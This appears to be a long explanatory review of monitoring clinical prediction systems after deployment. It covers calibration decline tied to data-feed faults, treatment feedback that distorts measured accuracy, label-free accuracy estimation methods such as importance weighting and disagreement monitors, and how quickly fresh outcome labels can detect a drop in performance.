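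In months when the share of missing inputs at System A was one standard deviation higher, the calibration slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower. The corresponding figure was 0.35 for late data and 0.05 for changes in patient demographics, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other systems also showed almost no link between demographics and the slope, but the strongest signal varied between systems. For System D, the imaging system, the strongest signal was a change in which inputs were available. When Kopanitsa repeated the pooled analysis four times, leaving out a different system each time, measures of data flow explained 21% to 28% of the variation in the slope, and measures of the patient population explained 5% to 7%.

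If a model already uses a patient's age, and age affects the outcome as it did before, the model will correctly assign higher risks to an older set of patients. It can handle that kind of covariate shift, but it cannot correct for a laboratory result that it never receives. Ötles and Oh likewise traced most of their model's decline to changes in how the software obtained and processed the data, and little of it to changes in patients or clinical routines.

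These signals are useful because they are available as soon as the model runs. A hospital can count missing blood results the same day, but it has to wait up to eight weeks to learn whether one of System C's diagnoses was right. Kopanitsa therefore proposes that hospitals use data-flow measures to trigger an investigation, and use outcomes later to confirm how much damage occurred. In the meantime, they could repair the data feed, adjust the threshold or suspend the system.

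It is less clear how much time this would have saved in the four systems. System A's outcomes arrived within three days and its calibration declined over many months, so routine checks against outcomes would also have caught the problem early. Even an eight-week lag is short compared with a two-year decline. Early signals matter more when conditions change within weeks, as they did when sepsis alerts surged in 2020. Kopanitsa also gives no threshold for how many missing inputs should cause concern, and without one a hospital cannot know how many false alarms to expect.

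Missing data and poor calibration were associated, but a third factor, such as a reorganisation of the wards, could have caused both. Each system contributed at most 24 monthly observations, over which missing data rose and calibration fell. Kopanitsa is the study's only author, does not name the systems and worked with restricted data, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the same products behave differently elsewhere. Agreement with Ötles and Oh makes the general finding more credible than one organisation's data could, but the exact rates of decline may not apply anywhere else.

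### When a correct warning counts as false

Kopanitsa also did not model how the warnings changed the outcomes, although the paper acknowledges that they could. Such changes can make a successful warning system appear to deteriorate.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. A system flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. Doctors act on the warnings, and their treatment prevents 40 of the 60 from deteriorating.

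| | Before doctors see the warnings | After doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 150 flagged patients | 60 | 20 |
| Events among the 850 others | 40 | 40 |
| Share of warnings followed by an event | 40% | 13% |
| Share of events preceded by a warning | 60% | 33% |

The system flagged the same patients both times, and 40 of them are better off, but someone who compares the two columns without knowing about the treatment will conclude that the system's performance has collapsed. If the treatment had worked every time, every warning would appear to have been wrong.

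Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published model of deterioration in hospital. They used real patient records and assumed that some flagged patients received extra treatment. As they made treatment more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's predictions did not change. The final value is far worse than chance because the patients with the highest scores were now the least likely to suffer the event.

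Real effects are probably much smaller. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned of deteriorating patients at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts. Their findings most closely matched a simulated scenario in which an alert averts 10% of bad outcomes. In the example above, alerts would then prevent six events instead of 40, and the share of warnings followed by an event would fall only from 40% to 36%.

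The same feedback may have contributed to the decline in Kopanitsa's results, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. The slopes fell by 0.30 at Systems A and B, where warnings prompt treatment, and by 0.17 at System C, where the outcome is a diagnosis, which no warning can prevent. This difference would be expected if successful warnings had caused part of the apparent decline. But preventing a tenth of events would lower the observed rate among patients with a stated risk of 50% to 45%, and the fitted line for System A gives 41%. On that line, patients with low stated risks also had more events than predicted, which successful treatment cannot explain. The overall event rate at System A stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so the warnings cannot have prevented a large share of events unless patients were becoming sicker at the same time.

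System A's outcome, like the Sepsis-3 label, depends partly on what staff do. This can produce the opposite error, because a high score may lead staff to transfer a patient to intensive care, which makes the prediction correct.

### Predictions that make themselves true

This opposite error can be deadly when a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on older records gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. Doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. As more such patients die without the treatment, retraining lowers their predicted survival to 0%, and improvements in ECMO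 that might have saved them never show up in the data.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model's discrimination can remain good while its use harms patients. In its example, a clinic uses predicted survival to decide which cancer patients to treat. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis but would benefit from treatment, while those with slow-growing tumours would not benefit. The clinic treats the patients with slow-growing tumours, so the gap in survival widens and the model still separates the two groups as well as before. AUROC can therefore fall after deployment when care improves and hold steady when patients are harmed, so hospitals need to estimate what would have happened without the model.

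### Monitoring a system that changes its own outcomes

The most direct method is to hide the system's output for a random sample of patients and compare its predictions with their outcomes. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a hospital needs such data, kept up to date, to update a model safely. Otherwise, a new version of a heart-surgery score, for example, would estimate a patient's risk after a doctor had seen the old score and perhaps acted on it. But if the warnings help, hiding them leaves the patients in the sample worse off. Ansari and colleagues point out that this ethical problem grows once the system is part of standard care. The sample may also be too small. In the example, hiding the output for one in ten patients leaves only about 15 hidden warnings and six events that they would have predicted.

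A randomised trial of the treatment can serve the same purpose, and using data from both treated and untreated patients can reduce the number of patients needed. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, used a trial that randomly assigned 1,518 patients discharged from the University of Michigan's hospital to receive or not receive check-in phone calls meant to prevent readmission. The hospital wanted to know whether Epic's model predicted readmission better than LACE, the risk index it already used. The standard method uses only patients who received no calls, because the calls may have changed the outcomes of the rest. Chen and colleagues also used the patients who did receive calls, weighting each by a value based on the estimated chance of readmission without the calls. The standard method needed more than 1,000 trial patients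 to have an 80% chance of detecting Epic's modest advantage, while the new method needed about 200. This reduction depends on good estimates of each patient's risk and of the effect of the calls.

Where randomisation is impossible, a hospital can look at flagged patients who received only the usual care. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, describe a monitor that compares untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time, adding up the discrepancies between predictions and outcomes until the total crosses a limit. They advise against pooling all untreated patients, because most have low predicted risks and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the system more. The method works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have had the event. It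 can also work if the two are related, as long as the resulting bias stays constant.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019 and the method raised an alarm in late 2020, although the chart suggests that the change had begun in May. The method could not identify the cause, which might have been new rules for anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of operations or the effects of COVID-19 itself. Their simulations also show that heavy reliance on a system can make its failure harder to see. If doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, hardly any untreated high-risk patients remain, and a change that mainly affects such patients takes much longer to detect.

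Ansari and colleagues propose calculating the missing outcomes instead. In the example above, the hospital sees events after 13.3% of warnings. It estimates from other evidence that treatment lowered the risk of the 150 flagged patients by 26.7 percentage points on average. Adding the two figures gives 40%, the share of warnings that were followed by events before doctors could see them. The method recovered the true accuracy in simulations, including when another new test also prompted treatment.

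The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital underestimates that effect by ten points in the example, the corrected share is 30%. The estimate usually relies on the untestable assumption that the hospital has accounted for every reason why some patients receive treatment and others do not. The method also assumes one prediction per patient. System A made about twelve for each patient, so Kopanitsa could not have applied the formulas unchanged.

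Clinicians can also estimate some of the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes testing a model against recorded outcomes where treatment leaves no doubt about them, and against experts' judgements of what would have happened in the remaining cases. It keeps the two results separate because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Making these judgements takes clinicians a lot of time, and a prediction that agrees with them may still be wrong.

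The usual response to a decline is to retrain the model on recent data, but this can do harm if successful treatment caused the decline. Because doctors treated patients with dangerous signs, the new version may learn that such patients usually recover and stop warning about them. For CHARTwatch, Colacci and colleagues estimate that each retraining would lower the AUROC by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up. They suggest removing from the training data any flagged patients who had no event, since treatment may have saved them. That would also remove flagged patients who were never in danger, and the model could learn from those cases to give fewer false alarms.

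## Estimating accuracy before the outcomes are known

Before any new outcomes arrive, a hospital that doubts an old test score has the old cases with their outcomes, the new cases without them, and the system's answers on both. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many ways to estimate from these data how often the system is right on the new cases. Each method depends on an assumption about what has changed, and the hospital usually can't check that assumption with the same data.

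### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, and 60% of the cases it now receives are of a kind that never appeared in its test. On the familiar 40%, it is still right 98% of the time. Now imagine two worlds in which the new cases have identical inputs and the system gives identical answers. In one world, all its answers on the unfamiliar cases are right, and its overall accuracy is

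0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 100% = 99.2%.

In the other world, every unfamiliar case has the opposite outcome, so all those answers are wrong and the accuracy is

0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 0% = 39.2%.

Without the new outcome labels, the available information is the same in both worlds, so any formula must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 69.2%, halfway between the two true accuracies, is off by 30 points in each world, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

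Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even someone who knows the old data distribution and the distribution of new inputs exactly can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary system only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between inputs and outcomes in the new data. No method of estimating accuracy can therefore work for every kind of shift.

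The gap in accuracy between the two worlds equals the share of unfamiliar cases. If that share were 2% instead of 60%, the accuracy would lie between 96% and 98%, and the hospital might not need to know more. Counting unfamiliar cases can therefore show how low the accuracy could be, provided that accuracy on the familiar cases has not changed.

Even when every input is familiar, two reasonable assumptions can lead to different estimates of accuracy. Garg and colleagues show this with two bell curves, but a medical test provides a simpler example. Suppose a system declares patients infected whenever a quick test is positive. Of 1,000 earlier patients, 100 were infected. The test was positive for 80 of them and for 45 of the 900 who were not infected, so the system was right for 93.5% of the patients. Then the share of positive tests rises from 12.5% to 42.5%.

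One possible reason is that family doctors have started to send the hospital everyone who tests positive. This is a covariate shift, because a patient with a given test result is as likely to be infected as before. The system's accuracy is then 83.4%. Another possible reason is an epidemic. Infected people still test positive 80% of the time, but there are more of them. This is a label shift, because the outcomes change in frequency while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Half the patients are then infected, and the accuracy is 87.5%.

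The test results are the same in both cases, but about 285 of every 1,000 patients are infected in one and 500 in the other. The hospital can choose between the two estimates only if it knows from some other source why positive tests have become more common.

### Reweighting the old cases

Importance weighting is the standard method for a covariate shift. Each old case receives a weight, which is the share of such cases now divided by their share in the test. In the earlier worked example, routine cases fell from 90% of the total to 40%, and unusual ones rose from 10% to 60%. The weights are 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.444 for a routine case and 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 for an unusual one. The estimated accuracy is the weighted average:

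0.90 × 0.444 × 98% + 0.10 × 6 × 70% = 81.2%.

This is the correct figure, and the hospital has obtained it without a single new outcome. But the estimate is less precise than the original score, because it depends heavily on a small part of the test set. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

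10,000² / (9,000 × 0.444² + 1,000 × 6²) ≈ 2,650.

The 10,000 old cases now carry about as much information as 2,650 cases from the new mix would. The margin of error rises from 0.4 to about 1.7 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the 1,000 unusual cases. If the test had included only ten unusual cases, each would have had a weight of 600, and the effective sample size would have been about 28. With no unusual cases, there would be nothing to reweight, and the hospital would again be unable to tell which of the two worlds it was in.

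Analysts often cap the weights to stop a few cases from dominating the result. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap of 5. In the example, that cap would raise the estimate by about one point, because the system does worse on the cases whose weight it reduces.

Real records also rarely divide neatly into two kinds, so analysts usually train a second model to tell old records from new ones and calculate the weights from its probabilities. If that model misses an important difference, the weights won't correct for it.

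The more serious risk is that the 98% and the 70% no longer hold. In the earlier example of a concept shift, every weight would be 1, so the method would return the old score of 95.2% when the true accuracy was 81.2%. A hospital that reweighted its earlier patients in April 2020 to estimate the accuracy of its sepsis alerts would have assumed that a feverish patient was as likely to have sepsis as before the pandemic, although nobody knew whether this was true.

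### Outcomes known only for some people

Importance weighting also requires outcomes for a fair sample of the old cases, and hospitals often lack these because of the selective labels problem. Nobody learns the result of a blood test that no doctor ordered, for example. Missing outcomes and a change in the mix of patients can each distort an estimate, and correcting for only one of them is not enough. Suppose a hospital is considering a system that another hospital already uses:

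| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at the old hospital | 80% | 20% |
| Share of these with a known outcome | 90% | 30% |
| System's error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Share of patients at the new hospital | 40% | 60% |

The error rate at the new hospital will be 14%. Among the old hospital's patients with known outcomes, it is only 6.2%, because so few of them are older. Correcting only for the missing outcomes gives 8%, and correcting only for the different age mix gives 10%. To correct for both, each patient with a known outcome is weighted by the change in their age group's share of patients, divided by that group's chance of having a known outcome. Older patients' share triples and 30% of them have known outcomes, so each gets a weight of 3 / 0.30 = 10. Younger patients' share halves and 90% have known outcomes, so each gets 0.5 / 0.90 = 0.56. The weighted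 error rate is then 14%.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, prove that this kind of weighting gives the right answer under four assumptions:

1. Among old patients with the same recorded features, those with a known outcome are no more or less likely to have had the event than the rest.
2. The relation between features and outcome is the same at both hospitals.
3. Every kind of patient at the old hospital had some chance of a known outcome.
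4. The new hospital has no kind of patient who was absent, or extremely rare, at the old one.

The data can partly reveal whether the third assumption holds, but the first two are not directly testable.

Because large weights make an estimate unstable, Ulichney and Coston also train a model to predict the size of the system's error from a patient's features. They average its predictions over the new hospital's patients and use the weighted cases only to correct the model's mistakes. The error that remains in the estimate depends on products of the errors in the weights and in the model, so moderate errors in both do less harm.

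They tried the method on a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a prediction model at one hospital and estimated how well it would do at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. When they simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the true error, the method had the least bias at all three. Its advantage was smaller when they measured how far off the estimates typically were, which also counts random variation. By that measure, correcting only for the mix of patients did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for the missing outcomes did about as well at another.

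They then used real outcomes, which existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered a particular laboratory test. For identifying high levels of a hormone that signals heart strain, the error measured at the original hospital was well below their estimates for two of the three new hospitals. No one can know which figure was closer to the truth, because the untested patients have no result.

The first assumption is probably the hardest to defend in a hospital. A doctor may order a heart test because a patient looks grey and is sweating, but record neither sign. Tested patients are then sicker than untested patients with the same record. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor of this kind, all the methods they compared, including their own, became more biased as its influence grew. The same happened when they let the relation between features and outcome differ between hospitals.

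### Population changes mixed with faulty data

Both kinds of weighting also assume that the recorded inputs are correct. Leest and colleagues show what happens when some of the change is in the records rather than in the people, using the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will not renew. One month, the recorded listening activity drops. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match some subscribers with their listening records and filled in zeros. Those subscribers are as likely to stay as before, but the model's inputs show them as inactive.

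Importance weighting treats the drop as a real change in behaviour. A different method, optimal transport, assumes that the recorded values have moved but the outcomes have not, so it pairs each new record with an old one and carries over the old outcome. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of leavers that the model catches. The average errors were:

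| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records showed zero activity by mistake | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was true. When both changes occurred together, the company would have done better to ignore them than to use either method.

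The proposed solution is to reproduce the fault on old data. If the software logs each failed match, engineers can see what share of the new records the fault affected. They put zeros into the same share of the old records. Then they reweight the old data to match the new population, using only the features that the fault did not affect, and run the model on it. Since they know the old outcomes, they can count the model's mistakes. They can also repeat the test with one fault repaired to see whether the repair is worth making.

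In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, Leest and colleagues found that treating the two causes separately generally improved the estimates. In their main experiments, however, they assumed that someone had already identified each fault. They also point out that if listening records are unreliable, reweighting on other features cannot reveal that otherwise similar people have begun to listen less.

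The approach could suit hospitals where inputs are missing or late, as Kopanitsa described, provided they log these gaps for every prediction. It would not help with a fault that does not appear in the log, such as a new monitor that reads slightly high.

### The system's own confidence

Many systems give a probability with each answer, which offers another way to estimate accuracy. The simplest method is to average these probabilities. If a system is 85% confident on average, 85% of its answers should be right. This works only if the system is still well calibrated on the new data, and Garg and colleagues note that models calibrated on old data rarely are.

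Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence. Suppose the system was right on 90% of the old cases. The analyst finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceeded, say 0.72. If only 78% of the new cases exceed 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The method can tolerate some miscalibration in the stated probabilities, but the share of cases above the threshold must keep matching the share of correct answers. Its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods on a range of image and text collections, including artificially blurred or noisy pictures, rebuilt versions of older test sets and data from real applications.

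Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method must fail on some shifts, as their own proof implies. For example, a model may become more confident on unfamiliar data without becoming more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tested versions of a model saved during its training. Confidence and accuracy rose together on familiar data, but not on data of a different kind. The most accurate version had one of the worst scores for perplexity, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Some very confident versions still answered well, but when they were wrong, they had given the right answer almost no probability.

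A pure concept shift is even worse for these methods because it leaves the system's confidence unchanged, so the estimate stays at the old accuracy however the outcomes have changed.

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, measured the accuracy of many models on deliberately altered datasets. They used the results to train an evaluator that predicts a model's accuracy from a summary of how the new data differ from the model's training data. The evaluator can assess models that were not used to train it, and it does not need labels for the new data. The researchers report that its estimates were accurate and required far fewer resources than conventional testing.

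The alterations to the images included changes in lighting, background and weather, and a filter removed any image whose original label might no longer be correct. The image evaluator was therefore trained only on shifts that left the right answers unchanged, and not on cases such as a new disease that resembles an old one.

### An alarm based on disagreement

A hospital may not need an exact accuracy figure if it has an alarm that goes off when the system gets worse and stays silent when a change is harmless. An alarm that responds to any unusual input does not meet this need. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), researchers trained 50 versions of a radar image classifier and compared each version's accuracy with the share of images that a detector classified as familiar. Only one of the datasets showed a statistically significant correlation,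 which was modest (between 0.30 and 0.36).

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe a monitor called D3M that uses disagreement between models instead. Many different models can fit the same old data about equally well. They mostly agree on cases like the old ones, because the old data determine the answer there, but they may give different answers elsewhere. If disagreement rises on the new cases, the old data probably offer little guidance about them. The monitor works in three steps:

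1. Training. The developers train the system so that its last layer holds a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. The system's official answer comes from averaging over this range. The monitor can also draw individual settings from it, and each draw acts as a slightly different model.
2. Calibration. The developers take a random batch of old cases that the system did not train on. They generate many alternative sets of answers, count how often each differs from the official answers, and record the highest rate of disagreement. They repeat this with many batches to learn how high the figure normally goes.
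3. Deployment. The monitor calculates the same figure for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the figures from the old batches.

Suppose each batch contains 50 cases, and in 90% of the old batches the most divergent set of answers differed from the official ones in nine cases or fewer. If a new batch produces 14 disagreements, the monitor raises an alarm. It does this without knowing any outcomes, and it no longer needs the training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep on the device.

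Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three sets of data on which models were known to have become less accurate. They set it up so that it would raise false alarms on fewer than 10% of unchanged batches. The table shows how often it detected the decline:

| Data | Source of the shift | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | Different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
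| Small photographs | Rebuilt test set | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Slides of lymph node tissue | Different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results for tissue slides are impressive because a laboratory could learn from 20 unlabelled slides that something was wrong. The heart disease results are much less reliable. With batches of 50 cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten repetitions, so a hospital could not count on getting the average rate. At that batch size, an older method, Detectron, did better than D3M on the heart records and the photographs, detecting 82% and 83% of the declines. But Detectron requires keeping the training data and adjusting a model for every check.

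A false alarm rate of 10% may also be too high in practice. A hospital that checked one batch a week would get about five false alarms a year even if nothing changed. It could require stronger disagreement before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more real declines or need larger batches.

Nguyen and colleagues also used records from general medical wards to predict which patients would die within 14 days. They trained a model on patients from before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year. Its performance barely fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while the comparison methods did so more readily. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added increasing numbers of older patients to the new data. Performance clearly dropped, and every method, including D3M, detected the change. On hospital records, D3M's main advantage was therefore that it raised few alarms when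 a change was harmless. The tests did not include a naturally occurring decline.

Their mathematical guarantees assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. After a new treatment protocol, the alternative models might all agree with the system and be wrong, because they learned from the same outdated records. The monitor can also fail when that relation is stable, since alternative models that already disagree widely on old cases may disagree no more on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M then detects a decline about as rarely as it raises a false alarm, however many cases it examines. This is less likely with a more accurate system, because models that fit the old data as well as it does have less room to disagree.

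### Accuracy on the line

All these methods are based on the premise that a shift can make an old score badly misleading. Some evidence supports a more optimistic view, that the score falls by a predictable amount. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, including modern neural networks and much simpler methods. They tested each model on data like its training data and on data from a different source, then plotted one accuracy against the other after a standard rescaling that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

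In most of their comparisons, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new data for 1,060 models tested on a rebuilt collection of small photographs, and 99.6% for 219 models tested on the rebuilt ImageNet. The pattern also held for a shift that arose in practice. The researchers trained 162 models to classify satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018 in the region where each model did worst. The line explained 98.4% of the variation in that test.

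This helps someone choosing between systems, because the stable ranking seen on the rebuilt ImageNet extends to other shifts. It would also mean that ordinary improvements, such as more training data, usually help under a shift.

Models generally lose accuracy when the data change, but the size of the loss varies from one shift to another. Drawing the line that relates old accuracy to new accuracy therefore requires the new accuracy of at least a few models, which requires new outcome labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer, which needs no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow almost the same one. An analyst can therefore draw the line from agreement and use it to estimate a system's new accuracy from its old accuracy.

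This works only where accuracy follows a line, and Miller and colleagues found exceptions. In the one most relevant for hospitals, models had to recognise tumour tissue in slides from breast cancer patients at a hospital that had not supplied any training data. Laboratories differ in how they stain and photograph slides. Models that were right 95% of the time on slides from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A buyer could not have told from the original 95% score how accurate a model would be at the new hospital.

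Later researchers found that the relation can even be reversed. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report several real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on the old data did worse on shifted data. They warn that selecting models by accuracy on the old data, a common and recommended practice, will miss the best ones in such cases. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that errors in the training labels, combined with irrelevant input features, can be enough to cause a reversal.

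Another cause is a shortcut, such as the hip-fracture model's apparent reliance on the make of scanner. As long as the scanner is linked to fractures, a model that relies on the link more scores better. If the link reverses at another hospital, that model does worse than one that never learned it.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line appears so often because most standard test collections contain no shift that makes a model's shortcuts reduce its accuracy. They derive the conditions under which a shift would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading collections they examined showed the line and therefore do not test for this reliance. The researchers suggest building better tests around events that changed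 the data naturally, such as a pandemic. If they are right, the evidence for the line comes mainly from mild changes and is little guide to the abrupt ones that worry hospitals most.

Shortcuts also make agreement between models misleading. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when the data contained no shortcut, but was higher than accuracy when it contained one. Models that have learned the same shortcut make the same mistakes, so they agree even when they are wrong, and an accuracy estimate based on their agreement would be too high.

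A linear relationship between models' accuracy on old and new data can also hold for a whole dataset but fail for most of the cases in it. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Across the models, accuracy on the old data and on the new images had a correlation of 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 of the new images (77%), the correlation was −0.60.

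An example with two invented models shows how this is possible. Model A scores 85% on the old data and Model B scores 90%. Of 1,000 new images, A gets 80% right in a group of 770 and 60% right in the other 230. B gets 78% and 80% right in the same two groups. B is more accurate overall, at 78.5% to A's 75.4%, as the old scores suggested, but it is the worse choice for the group of 770, which is more than three-quarters of the images.

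The researchers found their subset by searching for images that would produce a negative correlation, and such a search could find one by chance. To guard against this, they chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation on others. Randomly chosen subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed hardly any correlation, so the subset was not simply a collection of difficult or mislabelled pictures. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation varied a lot in size, and was only 6% of the images in a collection of drawings and photographs of objects.

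On the X-rays, models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or with an enlarged outline of the heart and central chest. A hospital that treats many such patients could choose the model with the highest score and get worse readings than a lower-scoring model would have given.

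## How fast fresh outcome labels can restore an accuracy claim

A hospital that doubts an old accuracy figure can collect new outcome labels and measure accuracy again. Unlike estimates made without labels, this works for any kind of shift. But it takes time, and the result is useful only if the data stay much the same in the meantime.

### How long it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a system used to be right on 95% of cases and is now right on only 90%. The hospital compares the system's answers with the outcomes of new cases and raises an alarm if there are too many errors. It wants at most a 5% chance of an alarm if the accuracy is still 95%, and an 80% chance of one if the accuracy has dropped to 90%. The usual approximate formula gives the number of cases it needs:

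[(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150.

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In 150 cases, the hospital should expect seven or eight errors at the old accuracy and 15 at the new one. Both counts vary by chance, so the hospital could not reliably distinguish the two accuracies with a much smaller sample.

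If the hospital obtains 20 labels a day, it needs about eight days' worth. If each label also arrives two weeks after the system's output, as the slowest ones did for the sepsis system that Kopanitsa followed, the answer comes about three weeks after the drop. Larger drops are quicker to detect:

| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Labels needed | Days' worth of cases | Days until the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
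| 93% | 820 | 41 | 55 |
| 90% | 150 | 8 | 22 |
| 81% | 25 | 2 | 16 |

When accuracy drops a lot, nearly all the delay is label lag, so collecting more labels a day hardly helps. Even for the drop to 90%, doubling the supply to 40 labels a day would shorten the delay by only four days, and no number of labels could reduce it to less than two weeks.

Detecting a decline also takes fewer labels than measuring the new accuracy. With 150 labels, the hospital can estimate the new accuracy only to within about five percentage points. To estimate it to within one point, the hospital would need about 3,500 labels, or almost six months' worth.

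Waiting three weeks for an answer may be acceptable if accuracy drops once, for example because of a new scanner, and then stays at the new level. If the data change every week, the answer is always out of date. In the 24 American hospitals with sepsis alerts, the share of patients with an alert more than doubled within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case. A check that began with that first case would have produced its first answer at about the time Michigan paused its alerts, and that answer would have described the patients of the first week.

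### How far back to look

A hospital that tracks accuracy continuously must decide how many past weeks to include in the average. Suppose the accuracy is close to 90% and falls by half a point a week, and the hospital gets 140 labels a week. A short window contains few labels, so the result is noisy. A long one contains old cases, so the result is out of date by about half the length of the window:

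| Window | Labels | Margin of sampling error | Error from old cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 140 | 5.0 points | 0.25 points | 5.2 points |
| 4 weeks | 560 | 2.5 points | 1 point | 3.5 points |
| 12 weeks | 1,680 | 1.4 points | 3 points | 4.4 points |

A four-week window is close to the best choice here. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) shows that the best window is proportional to the weekly drift raised to the power −2/3, and the smallest achievable error to the drift raised to the power 1/3. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error is twice as large. In the example, if the drift were four points a week, the best window would be just over a week and the total error would be about seven points.

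Label lag adds to this error. If the newest label is two weeks old and accuracy falls by four points a week, the estimate is another eight points too high, regardless of the window's length.

The hospital does not know in advance how the data will drift, and according to *The Window Dilemma* (2026), the vast majority of drift detectors leave the user to set the window length. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) warns that large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes. Han, Huang and Wang propose a method that chooses the window from the data. It compares the average over each window with the averages over the shorter, more recent windows inside it. If the averages differ by more than chance can explain, the older cases are probably out of date, and the method counts this against the longer window.

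The resulting error is provably close to the best that any window could have achieved, even though the method doesn't require the rate of change as an input. After an abrupt change, it does about as well as an analyst who knows the date of the change and discards everything older. But that analyst has only the labels that have arrived since the change, and in the example none arrive in the first two weeks.

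### Changed data and worse performance

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as formal hypothesis testing, with known error rates. They argue that hospitals should test separately whether the data distribution has changed and whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance the hospital has chosen. A hospital can test for changes in the inputs as soon as they arrive, but it needs outcome labels to test performance directly.

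Neither result implies the other. The system in the earlier example is right on 98% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones. If unusual cases fall from 10% of the total to 5%, the data have changed, but accuracy rises from 95.2% to 96.6%. With enough records, a test for changed data will also detect differences too small to matter. Conversely, a pure concept shift can ruin performance without changing the inputs.

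How strange new inputs look is also an unreliable guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Moving the digit within the picture arguably looks like the least harmful distortion to a person, but it was the only one that consistently and seriously reduced the network's accuracy. The network was much more accurate on blurred digits and on digits with a zigzag drawn across them.

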